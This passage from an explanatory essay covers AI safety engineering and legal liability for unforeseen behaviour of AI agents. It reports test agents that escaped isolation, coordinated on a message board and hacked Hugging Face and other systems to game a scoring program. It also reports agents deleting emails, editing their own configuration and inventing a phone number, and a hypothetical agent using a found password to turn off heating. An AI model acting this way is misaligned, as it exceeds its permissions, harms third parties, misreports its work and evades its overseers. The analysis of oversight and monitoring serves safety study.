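The other recall that November followed a crash at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. As Tiền Phong describes it, the car correctly stopped at the officer's signal, but passing vehicles then hid the officer from view. Once the vehicles had passed, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle.

### Robust to listed hazards, fragile to others

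Dietterich describes engineered systems as "robust yet fragile", drawing on Jean Carlson and John Doyle's theory of *highly optimised tolerance*. In this theory, tuning a design to expected disturbances makes it more sensitive to unexpected ones and to its own flaws.

A small calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose a company has 90 units of money to spend on two hazards. Hazard A causes 80% of dangerous encounters and hazard B 20%, and the harm per encounter is inversely proportional to the money spent on that hazard. With $r_A$ and $r_B$ as the amounts spent, the average harm is

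$$J = \frac{0.8}{r_A} + \frac{0.2}{r_B}, \qquad r_A + r_B = 90$$

The best choice is to spend 60 on A and 30 on B, which gives an average harm of 0.020. An even split would give 0.022, so optimisation reduces the harm by 10%. But if the proportions turn out to be reversed, the optimised design has an average harm of 0.030, which is 35% worse than the even split.

The even split protects the company against wrong estimates of how common A and B are. It does not protect against a third hazard missing from the list, which receives no money in either case. Optimising less is therefore only a partial answer, and the company also needs precautions that work even when nobody has named the hazard.

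Assurance researchers reply that developers can provide such precautions through *defence in depth*, several layers of protection that do not all depend on the same assumptions. Bloomfield and Rushby take nuclear power stations as a model. One system runs the reactor, another intervenes if it begins to leave a safe range, and a separate, thoroughly verified system can shut it down. In a car, the learned driving software would correspond to the first system, and a simple emergency brake to the last. They argue that many different circumstances can lead to a crash, but only a few responses are possible in the final second, mainly braking and swerving. The brake can therefore work without identifying the object ahead as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a Onewheel.

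This is a good answer to the Uber crash, where the software detected an object for several seconds and was inconsistent only in how it classified it. It is less convincing for the other cases. The Cruise robotaxi had already braked, and the harm came from what it did next. A flooded road may contain no obstacle for a collision detector to find. Simple brakes also have known gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests in which existing emergency braking systems did not work at all against sideways collisions at junctions.

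Extra layers also help less if they fail together. If two systems each miss one dangerous situation in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both miss only one in 100 million. But if a tenth of the situations that defeat the first also defeat the second, both miss one in 100,000, a thousand times as many. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that there is no feasible way to prove independence, and that some situations are hard for every system to interpret. They therefore use the second learned system to reduce how often the emergency system has to act, and do not rely on the two learned systems to guarantee safety.

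They also suggest dividing the ODD into much smaller *micro-ODDs*, each with its own guard. Radar with emergency braking might suit slow traffic, while a motorway needs a system that detects hazards further ahead and slows the car earlier. Each guard can then be simple enough to verify, though another component has to reliably recognise which micro-ODD the car is in.

Since no set of layers covers everything, Dietterich adds that an organisation should keep its design process "on standby", ready to revise the system when a new hazard appears. Response times can vary greatly within one company. Waymo restricted its cars on the day of the flood, but it released software to address the gate collisions almost two years after the first one cited by the regulator.

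## General-purpose models and agents without a fixed task

Waymo can keep its cars off flooded roads because it knows what the cars are for. The developer of a general-purpose language model often does not know what its model will be used for. One customer uses the model to draft contracts and another to repair payroll software, and the developer learns of many uses only after release, if at all. Many such models now also run as *agents*, AI systems that act through tools such as a web browser or an email account, with little or no approval of individual steps.

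In most of the cases so far, a system encountered something its makers had not prepared for, such as a leaf or a flooded road. An agent can also surprise its makers by what it does in an ordinary setting. It has too many possible sequences of actions for engineers to run a hazard and operability study on each one. If it chooses among 20 commands at each step, there are about ten trillion different sequences of ten steps, and a long task takes far more than ten steps.

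It is therefore hard to write an operational design domain for such a system. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, note that safety standards call for developers to state a system's intended use and its boundaries. But other companies adapt a general-purpose model, connect it to their own tools and use it in other industries, and there is no standard way to list all these dependencies. Developers can still limit an agent's permissions, for example by giving it access to a calendar but not to a bank account. Such a limit restricts the agent's actions in all conditions, but only if the agent cannot get around it.

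### Open-ended systems

Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some AI systems are unpredictable by design. They call a system *open-ended* if it keeps producing things, such as programs or scientific hypotheses, that are both novel and learnable to an observer. Let $M_t$ be the observer's ability to predict after seeing the first $t$ products, and let $L(M_t, A_{t'})$ be the error in predicting a later product $A_{t'}$. The system is novel if

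$$\forall t < t' \ \exists t^* > t' : \ \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t'})] < \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t^*})]$$

and learnable if

$$\forall t < t' < t^* : \ \mathbb{E}[L(M_t, A_{t^*})] > \mathbb{E}[L(M_{t'}, A_{t^*})]$$

Suppose the system invents board games. A reviewer who studied the first ten games and then stopped learning would always find some later game harder to predict than the ones before it. A reviewer who studied 50 games would predict the hundredth better than one who studied ten. This second condition, that more study improves prediction, excludes random noise, which nobody gets better at predicting.

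A safety test before release may therefore do little to predict what comes later. Reviewers might estimate that today's products carry an acceptable risk, but a product next year could exceed the limit. Sheth and colleagues contrast this with a system that maximises a fixed reward, where developers can at least expect behaviour that earns a high reward.

The unpredictability follows from the definition of open-endedness, so the argument applies only to systems that meet it. Sheth and colleagues accept that fully open-ended systems are not yet widely deployed, and place current agents on a continuum. The definition is also weaker than it looks, because it requires the prediction error to keep growing but not by any minimum amount. An error that rises from 0.50 to 0.55 and then ever more slowly towards 0.60 would meet it.

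A product can also be hard to predict without being dangerous, because risk depends on what the system can affect. A program that composes stranger and stranger melodies could remain open-ended forever, but if it can only print sheet music, it has no way to take money from a bank account, however novel its melodies become.

One of their examples involves OpenClaw, software that lets a language model work through a user's programs and accounts. A user had told an OpenClaw agent to ask for confirmation before acting on an email inbox. When the agent's working memory filled up, the software condensed the earlier text and lost the instruction. The agent began deleting the user's emails, and the user could not stop it remotely.

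This failure was foreseeable, though Sheth and colleagues present it as difficult to predict. Deleting emails is an ordinary function of an email program, and the user had foreseen the danger and demanded confirmation. Anyone who knew that the software discarded old text could have worked out that it might discard a safety instruction. If the email program itself had required the user's approval for each deletion, the agent's memory would not have mattered. The case is good evidence that a safeguard was in the wrong place, but it does little to show that agents are inherently unpredictable.

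In another OpenClaw case, which fits the argument better, an agent reportedly scheduled a nightly task that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Any test run before the change would have evaluated a different configuration from the one in use.

Some researchers think open-ended methods can aid safety by generating tests that people would not think of. Sheth and colleagues agree that this benefit is important, but reply that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict. Others expect groups of agents to develop cooperative behaviour by themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination is not evidence of safety, since a group can also coordinate on something harmful. Sceptics doubt that anyone can constrain such systems without making them useless. Sheth and colleagues answer that they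 want safety research before deployment, not broad restrictions on development.

Their own definition gives some reason for optimism, because an observer who keeps watching a learnable system gets better at predicting it. The argument therefore supports monitoring agents continuously and limiting their permissions, rather than concluding that nothing can be done.

### Capability thresholds

Companies that develop the most advanced models try to foresee hazards by defining *capability thresholds* in their safety frameworks, which are levels of ability that trigger specific safeguards. For example, a company might decide that once a model can attack well-defended computer networks, only approved customers may use it. The company can then act before anyone has been harmed, without having to predict who will attack which network.

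Other industries set limits on the harm itself. According to Ziosi and colleagues, British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A capability threshold does not specify such a probability. If attackers using a certain model succeed in 1% of attempts, ten attempts a year would lead to about one success per decade, while 10,000 would lead to about 100 a year. The risk is a thousand times higher in the second case, even though the model's capability is the same.

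Evaluators can also easily underestimate a capability, because they may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or worse tools than its later users will have. In the same example, a test with ten independent attempts would have a 90% chance of recording no successes, while someone who could make 500 attempts would have a more than 99% chance of succeeding at least once.

Many developers judge a new model by its *marginal risk*, the risk it adds to some baseline. If the baseline is the previous model, small increases can compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 10% would multiply it by about 2.6, although each one looked acceptable. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk could rise this way across the industry without anyone detecting it.

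They also list gaps that no choice of threshold would close:

- Developers can search databases of past incidents for things that might go wrong, but the reports are voluntary and favour events that attracted attention. The databases also cannot contain an event without precedent.
- Many safeguards are so new that nobody knows how reliably they work in practice.
- Safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and pay less attention to the tools and access it is given.
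- Most evaluations test one model in isolation, although agents increasingly interact with each other.

The paper deliberately offers no solutions. It appeared in February 2026, and by July all four gaps had become relevant to a single incident.

### Open-world evaluations

Researchers usually measure capabilities with *benchmarks*, large sets of tasks that a computer can grade. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) argue that benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Scores can be too high because developers can train models specifically for any task that is precise enough to grade automatically. An agent may also score too low because it fails for an incidental reason, such as a puzzle that a website uses to keep out bots.

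They recommend supplementing benchmarks with *open-world evaluations*, in which an agent attempts one or a few long, messy tasks, usually in a real setting. People may help the agent with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested. Experts then read the agent's logs and describe what it did, instead of reducing the result to a score.

For their first trial, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it in the App Store. They meant the programming to be easy and wanted to test whether the agent could handle the accounts, forms, privacy policy and review process. They used Claude Opus 4.6 with OpenClaw, told the agent that this was an evaluation, and checked on it daily.

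The agent wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People had to intervene five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a software crash. The fifth was avoidable, because the agent could not find login details it had already received. The trial cost about $1,000. The agent spent $25 of this on developing and submitting the app, and the rest on repeatedly checking whether Apple had made a decision. Partway through, without being told to save money, it changed its method and cut the running cost from $35 an hour to $3.

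When Apple's form asked for a telephone number, the agent invented one, although it had asked for help with the login details. The successful outcome would have hidden this problem, which the researchers discovered only when they later reviewed the logs. They suggest that their instructions may have contributed, since they had told the agent that they would count avoidable requests for help. Apple also approved the app even though its sound switch did nothing.

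This single run shows that an agent can publish an app almost by itself, which was enough reason for the researchers to warn Apple four weeks before announcing the result. But it provides very little evidence about how often an agent would succeed. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, one success in one attempt only rules out success rates below 5%, at 95% confidence. A single run is even less useful for ruling out bad behaviour, because an agent that does nothing harmful in one run might still do something harmful in up to 95% of runs.

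Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that such trials are hard to repeat and cannot reliably rank models. Reviewers can also miss things in logs, which may contain hundreds of millions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. The researchers therefore recommend that a second program monitor the agent while it works. Open-world evaluations are a good way to discover behaviour that nobody thought to test for, but developers need many more runs to measure how common it is.

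### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs before release, and it ran this one with reduced safeguards to measure the models' full ability. A company that relies on capability thresholds has to run such tests, so it also has to assume that the tests are safe.

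OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the dates. For each event, the table's last column adds an assumption that the event contradicted.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training left a note for other agents | Agents with separate tasks work separately |
| 26 May | An agent gained access to the internet | The test environment is isolated |
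| 4–8 July | Agents overloaded an internal service; OpenAI rebuilt it, and agents regained internet access and set up a new message board | Repairing the service solves the problem |
| 9–13 July | Agents broke into a customer's application on the cloud platform Modal, then into Hugging Face | Agents that cannot solve a task stay within its limits |
| 13–19 July | Agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters | OpenAI would quickly notice an attack by its own agents |

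Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents were responsible. It reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but said the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models and data. OpenAI's security staff received an alert on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, it learned that the company had already done so.

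OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July. It later added that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more in other tests. It said the events had not affected its own customers' data.

During the investigation, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters unexpectedly blocked the work because they could not distinguish a victim's requests from an attacker's. The company instead used a freely available model on its own computers. The developers had designed the filters to stop attackers and apparently had not foreseen that someone might need to study an attack in order to stop it.

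### What the agents did and why

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

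The reason for joining that appeared most often in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could trick it. Many had already obtained the answers by cheating, but they had read a paper about the test and concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

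This behaviour resembles that of the CoinRun program, which kept running to the right after researchers had moved the coin. In both cases, a system skilfully pursued something other than what its developers intended. OpenAI found that one of the training runs used to produce the main model had rewarded increasingly complex cheating, which may have encouraged similar behaviour in the test.

The tasks also contributed. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task had no good way to stop.

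The message board made matters worse. One agent wrote that it should not harm real systems, but went ahead after another posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical, but this did not stop the others. This supports Sheth and colleagues' point that cooperation between agents does not guarantee safety.

### Warnings before the breach

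Hugging Face wrote that the attack matched a scenario the industry had been forecasting, while OpenAI called it unprecedented. Both descriptions are reasonable at different levels of detail. Nobody could have been expected to predict the message board's exact contents or the particular software flaws the agents found. But an agent's escape from a test was foreseeable enough to justify monitoring the test and being ready to stop it.

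OpenAI also had more specific warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several that the company missed or failed to act on. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with the overloaded service in July did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the service, and the tests resumed. It is therefore misleading to say simply that the company did not foresee the danger, because some people there had seen it, though not those who could have stopped the tests.

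OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The system was not running on these tests. The claim deserves some caution because OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the system's ability to recognise this kind of behaviour, and it is easier to catch a known attack in old records than to catch a new one. The outside investigators did not check the claim, since the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their remit. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, which left out the warnings in May.

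OpenAI has since locked away the main model and temporarily paused part of its training of new models. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company is also training models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. The last two changes are particularly useful against unforeseen behaviour because they do not require anyone to predict how the next agent will escape.

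### Other incidents in 2026

McCabe's *Who should be held responsible when AI goes rogue?* describes a series of attacks reported since July, in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others hacked companies and interfered with government websites without their creators' knowledge. In the Hugging Face breach, the model's creators didn't know about the attack but did know about the behaviour that led to it. This matters for the growing calls to hold AI companies legally responsible.

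## Responsibility and negligence when behaviour was not predicted

Philosophers have disagreed for more than twenty years about whether anyone deserves blame for what a learning machine does, though many people would blame OpenAI for the attack on Hugging Face. Courts usually have to answer the narrower question of whether somebody failed to take reasonable care.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* in 2004. His argument, which Krook (2026) summarises in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, goes roughly as follows:

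1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict and control its behaviour.
2. The makers and users of a learning machine cannot predict or control everything it does.
3. The machine cannot be responsible either.
4. Therefore, when such a machine does harm, there may be nobody who is responsible.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes Matthias's claim that the manufacturer or operator "is in principle not capable of predicting the future machine behaviour". He thought that better engineering would not help. Society then has to choose between banning these machines and accepting the gap in responsibility.

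The argument that makers are not responsible for behaviour they could not predict depends largely on how exact the prediction has to be. If it has to be exact, no learning machine meets the standard, and no dog does either. An owner cannot predict which passer-by a dog will bite, yet we hold the owner responsible for letting a dog that bites run loose. If a rough prediction is enough, the makers of a machine can often supply one, and the argument applies to far fewer cases.

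Krook also raises the problem of *many hands*, an older difficulty from business ethics. When dozens of people contribute to a bad outcome, each may have done too little to deserve much blame. AI agents make this worse because their behaviour can depend on the developer's instructions, the user's request, text from a website and messages from other agents.

In 2021, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci argued that the term "responsibility gap" covers four separate problems, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises. The table applies them to an invented case in which a council uses a program to decide which blocks of flats to inspect for fire risk, and a block the program ranked as safe burns down.

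| Gap | What is missing | In the case of the fire |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | Someone who can explain the decision to others | The inspector cannot tell a resident why the block ranked low |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public bodies to citizens | The council cannot explain how it sets its priorities |
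| Active responsibility | Someone aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm | Nobody had the job of checking the rankings |

A remedy for one of these problems may do nothing for the others. If the council compensates the residents, for example, they still have no explanation. The lack of active responsibility is the easiest to fix in advance, because the council can assign that responsibility to someone. OpenAI had this problem before the Hugging Face breach, when the leaders who dealt with the overloaded service did not know about the agents' message board.

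*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) describes the debate since Matthias as one between fatalists, who think nothing can close the responsibility gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can deal with any remaining uncertainty. Some philosophers take a position in between. One proposal is that developers should answer for their systems even when they are not at fault, much as a parent apologises for a child who has broken a neighbour's window.

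### Moral crumple zones

Someone may be blamed even when nobody clearly deserves it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that blame often falls on the person nearest the machine, who may have had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

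The Uber crash in Tempe fits this description fairly well. In 2019, prosecutors decided that they had no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was later charged, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She deserved some of the blame for not watching the road, but Uber also deserved some for relying on her attention instead of an independent emergency brake.

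A company can also create a moral crumple zone by asking an employee to approve a system's decisions. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, warn that such employees may eventually stop using their own judgement. Someone who has to approve 400 decisions in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The company's records will show that a person approved every decision, even though they had no real chance to catch a mistake.

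### The human choices behind the behaviour

Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, responds to the idea of a responsibility gap by pointing to the many choices people make before a machine acts. Someone chooses what the system should optimise. A developer selects the training data and corrects the model's behaviour, and another company may decide who can use the system and with what safeguards. The user then gives it an instruction. After release, someone either watches for harm or neglects to.

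Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an astronomical number of sides. The maker of an ordinary die cannot predict a roll, but knows the odds because the maker chose the number of sides. Suppose that rolling the same number five times in a row causes some harm. The chance of this in five rolls is

$$6 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^5 = \tfrac{1}{1296} \approx 0.08\%$$

If a million people each roll the die five times, about 770 of them (0.077%) will cause the harm, and the maker could have worked this out before selling any dice. Hilbert gives 0.01%, which is the chance for one particular number. The maker should therefore change the design or warn the buyers. A buyer who ignores a clear warning takes on some of the responsibility.

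Developers of AI systems sometimes have estimates of how many of their users are vulnerable. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. With 900 million weekly users, that is 630,000 people. The company can therefore predict that many vulnerable people will use the product, even though it cannot predict which of their conversations will go wrong.

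Hilbert divides responsibility by asking which choices each party made, whether those choices caused a foreseeable harm, and how large each party's share should be. In one example, a chatbot receives a message about a school shooting and then searches for a map of a particular school and for local gun shops. It raises no alarm because the company that designed the chat interface had removed its memory between messages. Hilbert assigns more of the responsibility to that company than to the developer of the underlying model.

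The argument that human choices lie behind every output is a good answer to the claim that the machine alone caused the harm, but a weaker answer to the claim that nobody could have foreseen it. The makers of the X-ray classifier sold in early 2019 chose its objective, its training data and its customers, but it would be unfair to blame them for the first COVID-19 patients it mislabelled. Human choices lie behind harmless outputs as well as harmful ones, so a choice alone does not establish fault. Hilbert accepts that responsibility weakens when people could not foresee the result.

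The people who made the choices may also be impossible to find. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses what should happen when an agent with no identifiable owner does harm. An agent that pays for its own computing could keep running after its owner has died. A victim would then have nobody to sue, even though somebody set the agent's objective.

### How negligence works

The victim cannot sue the agent either. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) finds that the law treats AI systems as objects wherever it has ruled on the matter. When an object causes harm, the law either holds a person or company responsible or treats the event as an "act of god" for which nobody has to pay.

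*Negligence* is the usual basis for a claim when someone causes harm by accident and the victim has no contract with them. The details vary by country, but in English law and the systems derived from it, the victim generally has to prove four things:

- **Duty:** the defendant had a legal duty to take care not to harm people in the victim's position.
- **Breach:** the defendant did not take reasonable care.
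- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened if the defendant had taken that care.
- **Foreseeable harm:** the harm was of a kind that a reasonable person in the defendant's position could have foreseen.

In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand expressed the test for breach as a formula. Let $B$ be the cost of a precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

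$$B < P \times L$$

English courts weigh the same factors but do not normally calculate anything. Both approaches consider what the defendant could have known, since $P$ is the probability as it reasonably appeared at the time.

### The kind of harm and the way it happens

The rule about foreseeable harm comes from the case *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and the oil drifted to a wharf where welders were working. Hot metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the fire badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the defendants could not reasonably have known that furnace oil would burn on water. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, ruled that the defendants were not liable for the fire because it was a different kind of damage from the fouling of the wharf, which they could have foreseen.

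Under *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a victim does not have to prove that the exact accident was foreseeable. Post Office workers in Edinburgh left an open manhole under a tent during a break, with lit paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy went in with one of the lamps, and it fell into the hole. The paraffin vaporised and exploded, and the boy was severely burned. The explosion was unforeseeable, but the House of Lords ruled in the boy's favour because burns were the kind of harm anyone could have expected if a child handled a paraffin lamp.

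The two cases settle in principle how much detail a person must be able to foresee, but judges can still disagree about what counts as one kind of harm. In *Doughty v Turner* (1964), a factory worker knocked a lid into a vat of molten chemicals. Everyone knew that the liquid could splash and burn someone, but not that the lid would break down in the heat and make the liquid erupt a minute or two later. The Court of Appeal rejected a claim by a man burned by the eruption, although a splash would have burned him too. The decision is hard to reconcile with *Hughes*.

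Whether a court finds a harm foreseeable also depends on the evidence presented. The owners of ships damaged in the Sydney fire brought their own case and presented different evidence about the oil. This time, the Privy Council decided that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire. Since the crew could have prevented the spill at no expense, that risk was enough to make the defendants liable.

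### An agent that turns off the heating

Suppose a letting company uses an AI agent to manage repairs and heating in its flats. In December, the company tells the agent to save money on heating in empty flats. One tenant is in hospital, and her email account sends an automatic reply saying she is away. The agent treats her flat as empty. It has no access to her boiler, but it finds the installer's password in an old email and uses it to turn the boiler off. The temperature drops to −8°C, a pipe bursts, and the water ruins the flat below. The neighbour sues the letting company.

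The company probably has a duty to take care not to flood the neighbour. To show a breach of that duty, the neighbour argues that the company should have required staff approval for every decision to turn off heating in freezing weather. Suppose this would have cost £300 in staff time over the winter. If the chance of a burst pipe without approval was 2%, and a burst pipe does £40,000 of damage, then $P \times L$ is £800. The precaution would have cost less than the expected loss, so the company should have taken it. Nobody has to list the ways in which the agent might wrongly turn off the heating, because the 2% covers all of them.

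Causation depends on what the staff member would have done. If they would have checked with the hospital or the tenant's family, the flat would have stayed warm. If staff approved everything without looking, the company could argue that the extra step would have changed nothing, but it would then have to admit to another kind of carelessness.

The company's best argument is that it could not have predicted the automatic reply or the stolen password. Under *Hughes*, this probably fails, because burst pipes are an obvious result of turning off heating in a hard frost, and the unusual way the agent did it makes no difference.

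Suppose the agent also uses the password to enter the installer's computers and deletes other customers' records. The installer's loss is a different kind of harm from a flood. Under *The Wagon Mound*, the letting company is not liable for this loss just because it could have foreseen burst pipes. The installer would have to prove that a reasonable letting company could have foreseen an agent damaging other people's computer systems. That would have been difficult in 2022 but would be easier now.

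### Whether autonomy makes harm unforeseeable

Some legal scholars think that AI agents undermine this way of deciding cases. In *Fluid Agency in AI Systems*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) say that modern systems behave partly at random, are shaped by interaction with the user, and can adapt to new situations. They argue that human and machine contributions become too entangled to separate reliably. They think courts should stop looking for the cause of each accident, and the law should move towards *strict liability*, which does not depend on fault, or towards compensation schemes.

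*Operational Agency* gives an example of how responsibility can disappear. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can reply that the request was lawful, and the developer that the product has many legitimate uses. The example is stronger in copyright law than in negligence, because direct infringement in American law requires a deliberate act of copying, while negligence requires only a lack of reasonable care, which could include giving an agent unlimited access and never checking on it.

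The same article is more optimistic about finding fault than *Fluid Agency* is. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine how a system pursues goals, what it predicts and which safeguards it has, and use this as evidence about the people who built and used it. For example, if an agent can predict that its next action will delete a customer's files but has no safeguard against doing so, its developer may have been careless.

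According to Reed and colleagues, Andrew Selbst argues in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless the system is explainable or transparent. This is a serious problem for users such as doctors. Suppose a tool misreads one scan in 200 and gives no sign of which one. The doctor can easily foresee that there will be errors, but rechecking 200 scans at ten minutes each to find one error would take more than 33 hours. The difficulty is mostly about breach, because the doctor knows about the danger but may have no reasonable precaution against it. The developer might have one, such as training the tool to flag poor scans.

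Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, takes the opposite view and defends the general rules of the common law. He describes how earlier inventions, from the printing press to the lift, provoked fear and then hasty laws. Legislators cannot predict how a technology will develop, so rules written for a particular technology go out of date, and large companies can influence them. A general duty to take reasonable care does not go out of date in this way because it applies even to machines that nobody has invented yet.

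Dickinson's argument fits the heating case, where rules from the 1960s gave a fairly clear answer. But a suitable rule can still be hard to use. The neighbour could identify a simple missing precaution, whereas someone harmed by a subtle fault in a model would have to prove what the developer should have done differently, usually without access to the model or its training data. Hilbert supports existing legal principles but considers this a gap. He suggests that courts should presume a system was defective when it causes a foreseeable category of harm, unless the company proves otherwise.

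Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, in *Locating fault for AI harms* (2025), consider foreseeability and reasonable care across the whole chain of companies behind an AI system. According to Reed and colleagues, they argue that it makes sense to hold a party accountable only if it both knows about the risk and can control it. Often, different parties have the knowledge and the control. Developers know their models' weaknesses but not how customers will use the models, while users know the task but may not know the weaknesses.

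In the heating case, the model's developer might know from tests that the model sometimes uses passwords it finds. The letting company knows that it keeps old passwords in its email. Either could argue that it did not foresee the break-in, although together they had all the information needed to foresee it. Reed and colleagues give several reasons why such information does not reach the user. Suppliers keep it confidential, or do not realise they have created a risk, or the risk appears only when somebody combines their products.

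Judging foreseeability across the chain of companies would stop them from benefiting from each other's ignorance, but it does not fit easily with ordinary negligence law, which depends on what each defendant knew or should have known. A court could partly achieve the same result by treating communication as a precaution. A reasonable developer would warn customers that its model uses passwords it finds, and a reasonable customer would ask about this kind of behaviour before connecting the model to an email account. This would not help with a risk that appears only when somebody combines two products, unless somebody had the job of testing the combination.

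There is some sign that courts will consider claims against companies further up an AI system's supply chain. Hilbert cites *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a chatbot linked to the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The court allowed claims to continue against Google, which did not run the chatbot but had allegedly contributed to its technology while knowing the risks.

### What courts and legislators have decided

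Few decisions so far deal directly with unpredicted AI behaviour. The best known is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother's death. It told him he could apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying a ticket, but the airline's policy did not allow applications after the trip. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from the chatbot. The tribunal rejected this argument, remarking that it amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

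The decision does not bind other courts, and the facts were easy because a wrong answer about fares is an obvious risk of a chatbot that answers questions about fares. The tribunal did not have to decide a case in which a chatbot did something nobody expected.

California has gone further by statute. Since 1 January 2026, section 1714.46 of its Civil Code has prevented a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of others. In the heating case, the letting company could not defend itself by arguing that the agent had acted autonomously, but it could still argue that nobody could have foreseen the damage to the installer's records. The statute therefore removes the crudest version of the responsibility gap but leaves courts to decide whether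 harm was foreseeable.

In August 2026, an appeal court considered whether a company accesses a website when its AI assistant does so for a user. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon sued under a federal law against computer hacking and at first obtained an order blocking the assistant. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, wrote for the appeal court that Amazon was unlikely to win. The law applies to a person who "accesses" a computer, and the court regarded the assistant as a tool, so it concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

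How the assistant works mattered to the ruling. It sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never communicate directly with Amazon's servers. Amazon had argued that Perplexity was responsible because its servers directed the assistant. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that in September the court left the ruling in place.

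WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) quotes the court's statement that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and was leaving negligence and similar claims open, so the decision should not be read as a general rule that users are responsible for what their agents do. The users in the case had also asked the assistant to shop on Amazon. If an assistant instead broke into a website that its user had never mentioned, treating the user as the one who did it could make the user a moral crumple zone, blamed for something they had little control over.

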